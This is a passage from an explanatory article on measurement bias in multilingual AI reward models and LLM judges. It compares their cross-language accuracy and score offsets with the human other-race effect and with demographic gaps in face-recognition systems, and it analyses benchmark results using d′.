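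Asian participants did about as well on white faces as on Asian ones, apparently because the white pairs were easier. A researcher who had tested only Asian participants would have seen no other-race effect. Comparing one evaluator's accuracy in Greek and in English has the same weakness, because the test may be easier in one language. A second evaluator, trained mostly on Greek, would help to show how much of the difference comes from the test.

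### Experience or motivation

One explanation of the effect is perceptual experience. People learn which features distinguish the faces they see often, and those features may distinguish other faces less well. The psychologist Tim Valentine's "face-space" model treats each remembered face as a point in a space whose dimensions are those features. In this space, own-race faces are well spread out, while other-race faces crowd together because the dimensions capture their differences poorly, so people confuse them. Other-race faces need not be more alike for this to happen. Meissner and Brigham cite measurements that found Japanese, Black and white faces equally varied.

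The other main explanation is social. People may classify a face as belonging to another group and then pay less attention to what makes it individual. On this view, someone could have the skill to tell the faces apart but lack the motivation to use it.

Some of the evidence that experience affects face recognition is quite direct. Most professional basketball players are Black, and Meissner and Brigham describe a study in which white basketball fans recognised Black faces better than white non-fans did. In an early training experiment, an hour of visual practice narrowed the gap in recognition between own-race and other-race faces. In another, training improved recognition of other-race faces, but the benefit was gone a week later. *Revealing the neural representations underlying other-race face perception* (2025) tested 20 white people from a very diverse city. They scored about as well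 on Chinese faces as 20 East Asian participants did, although they were still better at white faces.

Yet Töredi and colleagues note that the amount of contact people report having with another race explains only about 2% of the variation in the effect. Self-reports are a crude measure of how many faces someone has learned to tell apart, so experience could have a larger influence. Töredi and colleagues also point out that many studies of non-white participants find no effect. They suggest that members of minorities see more majority faces and have stronger reasons to tell them apart. That is plausible, but it does not help to separate the two explanations, because minority status would increase both experience and motivation.

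Wang, Laming and Andrews tried to separate them by looking at differences between individuals. Participants' skill with own-race faces, measured by d′, correlated with their skill with other-race faces at between 0.42 and 0.62. The correlation should be weak if people process the two kinds of faces differently. Asian and white participants also tended to find the same pairs difficult, and neither group consistently spent more time on own-race faces. The researchers concluded that group bias does not explain the effect.

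The correlations are weaker evidence against a difference in effort than they look, because they would be just as high if low motivation lowered every participant's performance on other-race faces by the same amount. Participants spent no more time on own-race faces than on other-race faces, which is better evidence against such a difference.

Experiments that manipulate group membership or status have given mixed results. In *On the Other Side of the Fence* (2014), Asian and European participants had an average d′ of 0.68 for own-race faces and 0.52 for other-race faces. Grouping the faces by university instead of by race did not remove the difference, which counts against the social explanation. *The impact of social motivation on the other-race effect* (2022) found that labelling people with high-status jobs raised participants' d′ for own-race faces. Motivation can affect recognition,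 but these participants showed no significant overall difference between races, so the experiment provides little evidence about what causes such a difference.

Both explanations may be partly right. In *The effect of implicit racial bias on recognition of other-race faces* (2021), the gap in d′ was smaller for people with more experience of the other race and larger for those with more implicit racial bias, but the full statistical model explained only about 18% of the differences between people. The experience explanation seems better supported, and it applies more naturally to a reward model. The closest parallel to low motivation would be a training loss that hardly changes when the model misjudges answers in a rare language.

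### Networks trained on one race

A face-recognition network gives two photographs a similarity score, and the system treats the pair as a match if the score is above a threshold. A false match occurs when photographs of two different people score above the threshold, and a false non-match occurs when two photographs of the same person do not.

Nagpal, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning for Face Recognition*, trained the same network design from scratch twice, once on only white faces and once on only Black faces. They measured the share of true matches each version accepted at a threshold that also accepted 1% of false matches. On white faces, the version trained on white faces accepted 79.2% of true matches, and the one trained on Black faces accepted 28.9%. On Black faces, the version trained on Black faces accepted 84.3%, and the one trained on white faces accepted 34.3%.

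Assuming the scores form equally wide bell curves, d′ fell from about 3.1 to 1.8 on the white faces and from about 3.3 to 1.9 on the Black ones. An offset cannot explain these drops, because the false-match rate was 1% in every case. The difficulty of the test cannot explain them either, because both versions were tested on the same faces.

The kind of photograph may explain part of these differences, however. The white and Black faces came from two different collections, so the test each version did well on also used photographs like those it had trained on. Nagpal and colleagues therefore tested both versions on a third collection, taken from the internet. On its white faces, the version trained on Black faces did about 22% worse than the version trained on white faces. That still suggests an effect of race, but a much smaller one.

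These networks had been trained on faces of only one race, whereas a reward model usually starts from a language model trained on many languages. The networks that Nagpal and colleagues took from other developers are a closer comparison. They had already been trained on 10 million or more varied photographs, and they did well on faces of both races.

Commercial systems have shown a crossover like the one in people. *A Deep Dive into Dataset Imbalance and Bias in Face Identification* (Cherepanova, Reich and colleagues, 2022) describes a comparison of algorithms submitted to a US government test. Those developed in East Asia did better on East Asian faces, and those developed in Western countries did better on white faces.

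### One threshold for everyone

When Apple introduced Face ID in 2017, it said a random person had about a one in a million chance of unlocking someone else's phone. Some Chinese users soon reported that their phones opened for other people. These reports cover only false matches, so they cannot show whether the cause was an offset or a loss of discriminability.

*Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), which retells this episode, gives examples that look like each fault. With the open-source network ArcFace, photographs of two different women tended to get higher similarity scores than photographs of two different men. Two photographs of the same woman tended to score lower than two of the same man. Both patterns held for white, African American and Asian faces. The two sets of scores were closer together for women, so d′ was lower.

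Differences between Black and white people often look more like an offset in scores. At a fixed threshold, most studies the paper reviews found more false matches among African Americans and more false non-matches among white people, as would happen if all pairs of African American faces received somewhat higher scores. The paper leaves out studies that report only ROC curves, because these don't show that two groups reach the same false-match rate at different thresholds.

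Small offsets have large effects in face recognition because developers set thresholds to allow very few false matches. Suppose a threshold lets through 1 in 10,000 pairs of different people in one group. If every score in another group is half a standard deviation higher, about 6.4 in 10,000 will get through, even though d′ is the same. A filter that must let through almost no harmful answers would be just as sensitive to an offset between languages.

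In a large 2019 report on demographic differences, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests commercial face-recognition systems, found that false non-matches (failures to match two photographs of the same person) were more common for white people in mugshot-quality photographs but more common for African Americans in poorer ones. So a difference that looks like an offset in good photographs may include a loss of discriminability in bad ones.

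Cherepanova and colleagues add that many, but not all, of the identification algorithms NIST tested showed racial or gender bias. The evaluators suspected that training data was partly responsible but could not check, because the companies keep their data and methods private.

### Why balanced data is not enough

If lack of exposure causes the problem, training on equal amounts of data from each group might fix it. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly for gender. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* reports an experiment by Albiero and colleagues, who trained networks on the same total number of people and photographs but varied the share of men. The table shows the percentage of true matches the networks accepted among white faces when the threshold let through 0.001% of false matches.

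| Men in the training data | Accuracy for men | Accuracy for women |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.9% | 97.7% |
| 25% | 98.6% | 97.6% |
| 50% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| 75% | 99.2% | 96.5% |
| 100% | 99.5% | 94.9% |

Leaving a group out of the training data lowered accuracy, particularly for men. But even with equal data for men and women, the networks were 1.8 points less accurate for women. The gap was smallest, though still present, when women made up three quarters of the training data.

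Cherepanova and colleagues ran a similar experiment with photographs of celebrities, in which the network had to find another picture of the same person in a large set. The gap in accuracy between men and women closed only when about 90% of the people it was trained on were women. The first examples from a group helped most, and the gains slowed once the group made up about 10% of the people in the training data.

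There is less evidence on race, but it supports the same conclusion. In a study that Cherepanova and colleagues summarise, networks trained on extra African faces performed more evenly across races than networks trained on balanced data.

Part of the accuracy gap between women and men came from the test photographs. Women's hair more often covers the ears and the sides of the face, so less of the face was visible to the networks. Albiero and colleagues masked the photographs and paired men with women so that both showed about the same area of face. Without retraining, the false non-match rate for African American and white women fell to men's level or slightly below. False matches were still more common among women, so hair does not explain the whole gap.

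Skin tone is another popular explanation, but a separate experiment did not support it. Researchers looked at pairs of different African American men whose scores were high enough to risk a false match. The men in these pairs had much the same range of skin tones as those in ordinary pairs, so darker skin alone does not seem to have caused the false matches in this group.

These results suggest that a modest amount of data in a neglected language could help text evaluators a lot, but that equal amounts of data in every language would not guarantee equal accuracy. For example, if a test's Greek answers were translated so poorly that the good ones no longer differ from the bad ones, more Greek training data will not restore the difference.

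### Judgments without a right answer

Whether two photographs show the same person is a matter of fact. So is whether the answer to a sum is right, in Swahili as in English. But there is often no such fact about which of two messages of condolence is better, and the reference label only records what some annotators preferred. If an evaluator disagrees with the labels more often in Hindi than in English, it may be worse at judging Hindi. Alternatively, Hindi speakers may disagree more among themselves, or the annotators' tastes may differ from those of most Hindi speakers.

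Some judgments about faces have no right answer. In *No evidence for an other-race effect in dominance and trustworthy judgements*, Wang, Quinn and colleagues (2024) showed Asian and white participants pairs of faces and asked which looked more trustworthy, or more dominant. Participants agreed with one another about as much on other-race faces as on own-race ones, and the two groups made similar choices. Lack of exposure may therefore harm some kinds of judgment and not others. For example, an evaluator might judge the tone of a Hausa answer well but miss its factual errors. However, agreement doesn't show that judgments are accurate, since people can share a mistaken impression of who looks trustworthy.

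*Implicit bias and experience influence overall but not relative trustworthiness judgment* (2024) reports that participants' implicit bias and their experience with the other race affected how trustworthy they found other-race faces overall, but had little effect on which of those faces they trusted more. This is close to a pure offset. Because there is no correct level of trust to compare against, the shifted average does not show whose ratings are wrong.

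## Ranking accuracy on the same items in different languages

The usual way to test an evaluator in other languages is to translate an English benchmark and count how often the evaluator still scores the better answer higher. Raising or lowering all Greek scores by the same amount doesn't change this count, so lower accuracy in Greek than in English means either that the evaluator is worse at telling good answers from bad in Greek or that there is a problem with the Greek items.

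### How M-RewardBench works

RewardBench is an English test with 2,985 items, each a prompt with one answer that people preferred and one they did not. Its Chat section has ordinary conversations, and its Chat-Hard section has pairs chosen to trick the evaluator. The Safety section mostly tests whether the evaluator prefers a refusal when a request is harmful, and the Reasoning section covers maths and code.

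Gureja and colleagues made M-RewardBench by translating these items with Google Translate. They removed items that depend on English letters, words or grammar, such as a request for two words that rhyme with "moon". They also removed some programming items that machine translation handles badly, which left 2,869 items per language.

To check whether the label for the better answer still held after translation, the team also asked native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish which answer they preferred in a sample of items. At first, they agreed with the English labels on 80% to 87% of items, depending on the language. After the team refined the data, agreement rose to 94% to 98%.

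The second set of figures is not an independent check. Most of the disagreements came from annotators who preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. The team treated these preferences as mistakes, discussed them with the annotators and updated the labels to fit what the Safety section tests. Nobody did this check in the other languages, including Hebrew and Greek, where some evaluators did worst.

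### Results for evaluators from 2024

On average, LLM judges were 3% less accurate on M-RewardBench than on the English original, and the largest drop was 6%. For classifier and implicit reward models, the average drop was more than 8% and the largest was more than 13%. The models are now old, but no later study has covered so many types of evaluator on these items. The table shows the range across languages for five of the models.

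| Evaluator | Type | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | LLM judge | 81.9% (Persian) | 85.2% (French) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | LLM judge | 73.2% (Korean) | 77.6% (French) |
| URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | Classifier | 64.0% (Hebrew) | 79.8% (Spanish) |
| BTRM-Qwen-2-7B | Classifier | 60.5% (Greek) | 75.5% (Portuguese) |
| Tülu 2 13B DPO | Implicit | 57.5% (Persian) | 73.6% (German) |

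GPT-4 Turbo was almost equally accurate in every language, while URM's accuracy varied by nearly 16 points. Size and training may explain this difference more than model type does, because the judges near the top were mostly much larger models.

The reward models were also weak in different languages. URM was least accurate in Hebrew, where BTRM's accuracy was close to its average. BTRM did poorly in Greek and Hindi instead. The amount of text online can't fully explain this, because it should make the same languages hard for both models. The language model that each developer started with probably matters too.

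URM's accuracy fell most in Chat, where it averaged 20.8 points lower than in English. BTRM's fell by 10.3 points in that category and GPT-4 Turbo's by only 1.6. Reasoning had the smallest drop, an average of 2.3 points across the ten best evaluators, perhaps because code and equations look much the same in any language.

An evaluator can be equally accurate in two languages and still give different verdicts on the same items. For example, it could get 80% of items right in both English and Turkish but get different items wrong. Gureja and colleagues compared each evaluator's verdicts in other languages with its verdicts in English, and no evaluator's verdicts matched completely. Gemma 2 9B was more accurate than Llama 3 70B across languages but changed its verdicts more often.

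### Newer evaluators

The average gap has since narrowed. Anugraha and colleagues ran a newer set of LLM judges and other generative evaluators on both benchmarks.

| Evaluator | English RewardBench | M-RewardBench average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.3% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.7% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 88.0% | 84.5% |
| Nemotron-Multilingual-49B | 89.6% | 89.0% |
| R3-Qwen3-14B (trained on English judgments) | 91.0% | 88.1% |
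| mR3-Qwen3-14B (trained on 72 languages) | 90.8% | 89.2% |

The gap between English and multilingual accuracy is about one point for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and 3.5 points for the small Qwen3-4B. The English and multilingual figures may not cover exactly the same items because M-RewardBench leaves out the items that did not translate.

Scores for classifier reward models have also risen. *CroCo* reports an average of 88.2% on M-RewardBench for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which was trained only on English preferences, compared with 76.2% for URM in 2024. The judge Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 90.8%, but another judge, Magistral-Small, scored 78.9%, lower than GPT-4 Turbo two years earlier.

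Averages like these can hide a serious problem in one language. If an evaluator's accuracy fell by 12 points in Hebrew and did not change in the other 22 languages, its average would drop by only half a point.

Because M-RewardBench has no truly low-resource languages, *Lost in Translation* adds Bengali and Kazakh in its own benchmark, MM-JudgeBench. A judge model sees an image, a question about it, and two answers, and picks the better answer. The researchers tested 22 models in 25 languages and showed every pair of answers in both orders.

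On the general part of the benchmark, GPT-5 was right on 81.7% of pairs in English and 80.6% in Kazakh. Its accuracy across all 25 languages ranged from 80.6% to 82.5%. With about 1,240 pairs per language, each figure has a margin of error of about two points, so these differences could be due to chance.

The weaker judges were not always most accurate in English either. GPT-5-Nano scored 71.2% in English, below its average of 73.2%. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 54.6% in English, 58.7% in Greek and 51.9% in Kazakh.

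Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite averaged 40.8%, worse than guessing, and did no better in English. The researchers counted a reply as wrong if their software could not extract a verdict from it, so some of these errors may be formatting failures. A judge that broke the required format more often in Kazakh than in English would appear worse at telling good answers from bad in Kazakh, even if its preferences were just as good.

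### Converting accuracy to d′

Zhou and colleagues report accuracy by language for four reward models and four LLM judges on the Chat and Safety sections of M-RewardBench. The next table gives the reward models' accuracy on Chat in six of the 23 languages. The d′ values in brackets are calculated with the formula for pairs given earlier.

| Language | BTRM-Qwen-2-7B | URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Skywork-LLaMA-8B |
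|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98% (2.90) | 97% (2.66) | 88% (1.66) | 99% (3.29) |
| Spanish | 98% (2.90) | 90% (1.81) | 78% (1.09) | 93% (2.09) |
| Ukrainian | 96% (2.48) | 86% (1.53) | 80% (1.19) | 91% (1.90) |
| Greek | 94% (2.20) | 85% (1.47) | 73% (0.87) | 85% (1.47) |
| Hindi | 93% (2.09) | 88% (1.66) | 75% (0.95) | 83% (1.35) |
| Hebrew | 97% (2.66) | 56% (0.21) | 82% (1.29) | 74% (0.91) |

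In Zhou and colleagues' results, Skywork-LLaMA-8B's accuracy fell from 99% in English to 74% in Hebrew, and URM's fell almost to chance. On both Chat and Safety, all four reward models were at least as accurate in English as in any other language. These figures do not support the paper's description of accuracy as "uniformly high" across languages, with variation of 5% or less within each evaluator. The paper's main finding, that scores for the same content shift between languages, does not depend on stable accuracy, but some of the evaluators whose scores shifted also became worse at telling good answers from bad.

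How precise are these numbers? The paper's tables list 2,300 items per section across 23 languages, or 100 for each language. The reward models' accuracies are all whole percentages, as they would be with 100 items. (The text gives a total of 36,800 items per reward model, four times what the tables imply, but that is what the four models' totals add up to.) With 100 items, the 95% confidence intervals are wide:

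| Reward model, Chat | d′ in English | d′ in Hebrew |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-LLaMA-8B | 2.3 to 4.1 | 0.5 to 1.3 |
| URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.9 to 3.3 | −0.1 to 0.6 |
| BTRM-Qwen-2-7B | 2.1 to 3.6 | 1.9 to 3.3 |

The drops in accuracy for Skywork-LLaMA-8B and URM are much too large to be sampling error. Hebrew's result may partly reflect bad luck, since it is the worst of 22 languages. But Gureja and colleagues also found that Hebrew was URM's weakest language on the full set of items, by almost nine points. URM's developers built it by further training Skywork-LLaMA-8B, so the two models' low accuracy on Hebrew should count as one finding.

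On Chat, BTRM seems to have been no less accurate in Hebrew than in English, but 100 items are too few to rule out a fall of about 1 in d′. It averaged 96.5% across the 22 other languages, only 1.5 points below English, whereas Gureja and colleagues found a fall of 10.3 points on the full Chat section. Zhou and colleagues' 100 items may have been easier, so their results may understate the loss. On Safety, BTRM's accuracy fell from 92% in English (d′ = 1.99) to 85% in Hebrew (d′ = 1.47) and 80% in Greek, Hindi and Persian (d′ = 1.19).

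Percentages near 100% again make some losses look small. Skywork-LLaMA-8B's six-point fall from English to Spanish lowers d′ by 1.20, while Skywork-Gemma-2-27B's six-point fall from English to Hebrew lowers it by only 0.37. The 1.20 figure is uncertain because Skywork-LLaMA-8B's 99% accuracy in English reflects a single mistake, and a second would have lowered its English d′ from 3.29 to 2.90.

The LLM judges' figures are harder to convert because Zhou and colleagues counted ties as correct, so a judge that gave every answer a 3 would be 100% accurate. The judges scored each answer in whole numbers from 1 to 5, so they must often have given both answers in a pair the same score.

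Suppose a judge rates the two answers as tied in 20% of English pairs and gets 90% of the rest right. In Hebrew, it rates them as tied in 50% of pairs and gets 80% of the rest right. If ties count as correct, its accuracy is 92% in English and 90% in Hebrew. If each tie counts as half right, because a coin toss would be right half the time, its accuracy is 82% in English and 65% in Hebrew.

The judges' reported accuracy on Chat still fell in Hebrew, from 93.0% to 87.1% for Qwen 2.5 72B and from 87.6% to 77.2% for Llama 3.1 70B. The real drops could be larger. Reward models mostly avoid the problem of ties because they give continuous scores.

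### Could bad translation explain the gaps?

Translation leaves some labels wrong for speakers of the new language. It can also make the good answer harder to tell from the bad one, for example by garbling the good one.

Gureja and colleagues repeated their tests with a weaker translation system, NLLB 3.3B. Accuracy was one to three percentage points lower than with Google Translate. GPT-4 Turbo, for instance, fell from 83.5% to 81.2%. These drops are smaller than many of the gaps between languages. However, they did not test human translations, so it is unknown how much accuracy is lost by using Google Translate instead of a good human translator.

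To limit such damage in MM-JudgeBench, *Lost in Translation* compared four Gemini models on two automatic measures of translation quality and chose Gemini 3 Pro, which tied for the best scores. A person inspected the items that scored low, and the bad ones were retranslated or dropped.

Comparing evaluators on the same translations gives better evidence. On Zhou and colleagues' Hebrew Chat items, BTRM was right 97% of the time and URM 56%, so the Hebrew answers must still have differed in ways that a reward model could detect. The evaluators also differed on the full benchmark, where GPT-4 Turbo was 2.1 points less accurate in Hebrew than in German and URM was 15.3 points less accurate.

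Wrong labels cannot explain URM's result either. A reward model with a true accuracy of 97% would score 56% only if about 44% of the Hebrew labels were wrong, and BTRM could hardly have matched 97% of the labels in that case. But label errors could explain smaller gaps. Hindi speakers still disagreed with the labels 5.8% of the time after the corrections. If that share of labels were wrong, an evaluator with a true accuracy of 90% would score about 85%. Some English labels are surely wrong too, so the extra error in Hindi is probably smaller than this.

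A mixture of causes is still possible. Clumsy Hebrew might lower URM's accuracy but not GPT-4 Turbo's, in which case URM would do better on Hebrew written by a native speaker. Gureja and colleagues found that implicit reward models were the most sensitive to the choice of translator, so poor text does seem to affect some evaluators more than others.

Translated benchmarks could also understate the gap between languages. Machine translations tend to keep the structure and style of the English original, which may make them easier to judge for an evaluator trained on English preferences. Answers that native speakers wrote from scratch might be harder for it to judge.

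A strong judge's verdicts seem to change little between languages when the translation is good. *MuRating* (2025) reports a test where GPT-4o compared 200 pairs of texts translated into Arabic and 200 pairs into Spanish, two languages chosen because the translations were good. Its choices between texts were highly consistent across languages, and more consistent than its scores for single texts. This does not show that the choices were accurate, since GPT-4o could make the same mistakes in every language.

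One section of M-RewardBench tests how well evaluators judge translations, so the researchers did not need to translate its items. The evaluator sees a sentence and two translations, and must pick the one human translators rated higher. In the easy version, GPT-4o was right on 95% of pairs translated from English into German and 87% from German into English. For Chinese, it was right on 98% of pairs translated from English and 91% into English. Most other evaluators were also more accurate on translations from English, so they did not judge text better just because it was in English. But the two directions used different sentences, and German and Chinese both have plenty of training data.

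### A benchmark built separately in each language

In *MM-EVAL*, Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024) argue against machine-translating a whole preference dataset, because subtle errors can make the labels invalid. Their benchmark's five main sections cover 18 languages in total, but none covers all 18.

| Section | Items | Languages | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 1,970 | 11 | Correct solution to a maths problem | Incorrect solution |
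| Chat | 444 | 7 | Reply that people ranked higher | Reply that people ranked lower |
| Linguistics | 450 | 6 | Correct answer about rhymes, homophones or alphabetical order | Incorrect answer |
| Language Hallucination | 1,203 | 7 | Reply in one language | Similar reply with foreign words mixed in |
| Safety | 914 | 10 | Refusal of a harmful request | Harmful reply |

Language models or Google Translate produced the answers in this benchmark's Reasoning, Language Hallucination and Safety categories, which make up 82% of the items, although native speakers revised those in Language Hallucination. *M-Prometheus* (2025), which introduces a set of multilingual judges, therefore overstates the native speakers' role when it describes the benchmark as mostly native-speaker data.

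Building items separately for each language avoids some translation errors, but an evaluator may then do worse in Galician just because the Galician items are harder.

Son and colleagues tested 12 evaluators. In low-resource languages, accuracy was 12.8% lower than in English on Linguistics and 18.4% lower on Safety, but higher on Reasoning.

The Linguistics result for low-resource languages rests on 75 items in one language, Galician. German has far more text online than Galician, yet three of the four OpenAI judges did worse in German. GPT-4, for example, scored 97.3% in English, 92.0% in Galician and 79.3% in German. Rhymes and homophones may just be harder in some languages.

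### Why low-resource languages did better on Reasoning

GPT-4o picked the correct maths solution 78.3% of the time in English, 82.3% in Swahili and 89.6% in Telugu. The higher Telugu score probably doesn't mean that GPT-4o is better at maths in Telugu than in English.

The likely reason is how the researchers made the items. They had a language model, Qwen2.5-72B, attempt each problem 32 times in the language of the question, then randomly picked one correct and one incorrect solution. Son and colleagues suggest that the model's wrong solutions were more convincing in English. Its mistakes in Telugu were probably cruder and so easier to spot.

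Another possible reason is that the English test kept mainly the harder problems. The researchers kept a problem only if the model produced both a correct and an incorrect solution, which left 115 of the source dataset's 250 problems in English and 222 in Telugu. The model probably solved most of the missing English problems every time.

So an evaluator could be worse at judging Telugu and still score higher on the Telugu test. The same could happen with any benchmark that uses answers a chatbot wrote in each language, because a chatbot's mistakes change with its skill in the language.

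### Why some evaluators did worse than chance on Safety

On Safety, GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the refusal in only 7.8% of pairs, and the reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM did so in 14.4%. An evaluator that could not tell the answers apart would prefer the refusal about half the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo told them apart very well but usually preferred the harmful one. Its d′ is about −2.0. The size of d′ measures how well it separated the answers, and the minus sign means that its preference was the opposite of the label.

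Son and colleagues suggest that the low scores come from the requests, which were designed to get around safeguards. The judges' instructions may also have contributed. Gureja and colleagues' judging prompt, adapted from RewardBench's code, lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail as criteria but never mentions safety. Son and colleagues used the same code for the OpenAI judges. A judge that followed such a prompt closely might well prefer a detailed harmful answer to a refusal. Reward models like FsfairX get no such instructions, so FsfairX must have learned its preference in training.

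These reversed preferences make the average fall of 18.4% hard to interpret. The table shows four evaluators whose accuracy changed for different reasons.

| Evaluator, Safety | English | Swahili | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-LLaMA-8B | 91.3% (d′ 1.92) | 65.6% (0.57) | 64.5% (0.53) |
| URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 78.3% (1.10) | 40.9% (−0.33) | 43.0% (−0.25) |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 22.8% (−1.05) | 7.5% (−2.03) | 8.6% (−1.93) |
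| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.5% (−2.14) | 6.5% (−2.15) | 15.1% (−1.46) |

In Swahili and Basque, Skywork-LLaMA-8B and URM lost most of their ability to tell refusals from harmful replies. FsfairX's accuracy fell too, but it separated the two more sharply than in English and favoured the harmful reply more often. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy was higher in Basque than in English only because its preference for harmful replies was weaker there. If an evaluator's accuracy starts below 50%, it rises when the evaluator gets worse at telling the two kinds of reply apart.

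Resource level only partly explains the differences in accuracy between languages. Galician counts as low-resource, like Swahili and Basque, but URM scored 77.5% in Galician, almost the same as in English. Galician is closely related to Portuguese and Spanish, so URM may have benefited from what it learned from those languages.

An evaluator could also get pairs in this section right without recognising harm, just by choosing the better-written answer. GPT-4o-mini wrote the refusals directly in each language, while Google Translate produced the harmful replies, and Son and colleagues say the refusals were more fluent. The difference in fluency is probably larger in languages that Google translates less well, in which case the drop for Skywork-LLaMA-8B would understate how much worse it was at recognising harm.

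Newer evaluators score higher on MM-Eval overall. The best average in 2024 was Skywork-LLaMA-8B's 76.2%, whereas Anugraha and colleagues report 85.0% for GPT-OSS-120B and 86.1% for their own mR3-Qwen3-14B. However, doing well on translated items does not guarantee doing well on MM-Eval. Nemotron-Multilingual-49B scored 89.0% on the translated M-RewardBench, almost level with those two models, but only 76.3% on MM-Eval.

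## Absolute scores for the same content in different languages

Pairwise accuracy can't reveal an offset, so researchers have to look at the scores themselves to find one. Two studies have done this across many languages, and their results seem to conflict. Son and colleagues found that in languages with little text online, good answers got lower scores and bad answers got higher ones. Zhou and colleagues found that scores rose as the amount of text fell.

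### Coherent and scrambled reading tests

The Language Consistency section of MM-Eval has the same content in 122 languages. The content comes from Belebele, a set of multiple-choice reading tests that human translators put into every language. Each prompt asks for an example of a reading test in a particular language. The good answer is a real Belebele item, with a passage, a question about it and four options. The bad answer combines a passage, a question and options from different items. In one bad answer, a passage about courier companies comes before a question about who started a period of colonization, and the options include "Football" and "Photographing wildflowers".

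Son and colleagues used 50 prompts per language and scrambled the items in the same way each time. Unlike in M-RewardBench, the text is not machine-translated, and anyone who can read the language would agree on which answer is better.

The gap between the average scores of good and bad answers tended to narrow as the language's share of Common Crawl fell, with good answers scoring lower and bad answers scoring higher. This happened with all three evaluators: GPT-4, the open judge Prometheus2-8x7B and the reward model Skywork-LLaMA-8B. The scores were compressed, but the averages alone don't show whether the evaluators also became worse at telling good answers from bad.

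### The Language Consistency Index

To summarise the narrowing in one number, Son and colleagues define a Language Consistency Index. Write ΔSᵢ for the average score of good answers minus the average score of bad ones in language i. The index is

LCI = (1/N) · Σ (ΔSᵢ / ΔS_max)

where N is the number of languages and ΔS_max is the widest gap in any of them. An evaluator with the same gap everywhere gets 1. The proprietary judges got about 0.8 or more, while the open judges and reward models struggled to exceed 0.6.

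The index does not account for the spread of the scores. The table shows how this could affect the results for three hypothetical reward models tested in English and Swahili.

| Reward model | Gap (English, Swahili) | Spread (English, Swahili) | Index | d′ (English, Swahili) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3, 1 | 1, 0.33 | 0.67 | 3, 3 |
| Q | 3, 3 | 1, 3 | 1.00 | 3, 1 |
| R, which adds 2 points to every Swahili score | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 1.00 | 3, 3 |

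Model P has the worst index although it separates the answers equally well in both languages. Q has a perfect index, but its d′ in Swahili is a third of its d′ in English. R also has a perfect index despite a large offset. So the index can miss both faults that matter here, a lower d′ in one language and a large offset.

The index also depends heavily on a single outlying language. An unusually wide gap in Portuguese, for example, would lower an evaluator's index even if its gaps in the other 121 languages were identical. An evaluator that barely separated good answers from bad in any language could still score close to 1.

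### Invented flaws and merits

The written reasons that judges give are better evidence of a real loss. Son and colleagues read some of the reasons Prometheus2-8x7B gave and found that they often described things that were not in the text. The model gave 5 out of 5 to a good English item about when human ancestors began to walk upright, but gave the Malayalam version 1. Its written reason was that the question was about a device's battery life and had nothing to do with the passage, although the item doesn't mention a device.

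The opposite happened with the scrambled item about couriers. In English, Prometheus gave it a 1 because the passage and question were unrelated. In Amharic, Prometheus gave it a 5, and its feedback praised a passage about library services, which doesn't exist either.

These two examples are from 2024 and come from one judge, but they suggest that a moderate average can hide extreme individual scores. Suppose a judge gives 5 to three quarters of the good answers and 1 to the rest, and does the reverse with the bad answers. The averages are 4 and 2, which look moderate even though every individual score is extreme. The chance that a good answer outscores a bad one, with ties counted as half, is only 75%. Rescaling the scores to bring the averages back to 5 and 1 would not correct any of the judge's mistakes.

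### Bad answers in 23 languages

Zhou and colleagues took 100 items from each of the four sections of M-RewardBench, in all 23 languages (including the English original). Four LLM judges scored answers from 1 to 5, following instructions that the researchers had translated into the language of the answer. Four reward models received only the prompt and the answer.

The judges' average scores ranged from 3.20 in Italian to 3.71 in Hindi, with English at 3.25. Reward models use different scales, so the researchers standardised their scores before averaging them. Average reward was lowest for English and highest for Greek. The rank correlation between a language's average reward and its share of Common Crawl was −0.81, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. This correlation was weaker for the judges' scores.

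The researchers then used the median score for each evaluator and section as the cut-off for all languages. The gap between the languages with the highest and lowest acceptance rates reached 43 percentage points for reward models on Chat-Hard. That figure seems to be an average over the four models, because the gap is slightly larger in the paper's example of a single model, Skywork-LLaMA-8B, which accepted 23% of the Safety answers in English and 67% in Ukrainian.

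Skywork-LLaMA-8B is an extreme case, though. Language explained 16.5% of the variance in its scores on Chat-Hard and 9.3% on Safety, but no more than 5.5% in any section for the other three reward models. The models also differed in which languages they scored higher. Average scores by language correlated at 0.59 between URM and Skywork-LLaMA-8B, which are closely related, but hardly at all between some other pairs.

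All these scores are for the rejected answer, the worse one in each pair. Zhou and colleagues mention this in an appendix and explain that good answers tend to bunch near the top of the scale, which would hide differences between languages. Using rejected answers makes sense for finding differences, but it makes them hard to interpret. Bad answers score higher if every score in Greek is higher, but they also score higher if the gap between good and bad answers narrows, as Son and colleagues found. The finding that scores rise as resources fall therefore doesn't establish that all scores shift upward (an offset), and it doesn't contradict the finding that the gap narrows (compression).

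### Why an unsure scorer gives middling scores

There is a simple reason to expect compression from an evaluator that understands a language poorly. Suppose the true quality q of answers varies around an average μ with variance V. The evaluator doesn't observe q, only an impression e that equals q plus random noise with variance N. It gives the score

s = μ + w(e − μ)

where w is how far it trusts its impression. With w = 1 it reports the impression as it is, and with w = 0 it gives every answer the average score. The expected squared error is

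(1 − w)²V + w²N

The first term is the cost of ignoring real differences in quality, and the second is the cost of passing on noise. Setting the slope with respect to w to zero gives the best value:

w = V / (V + N)

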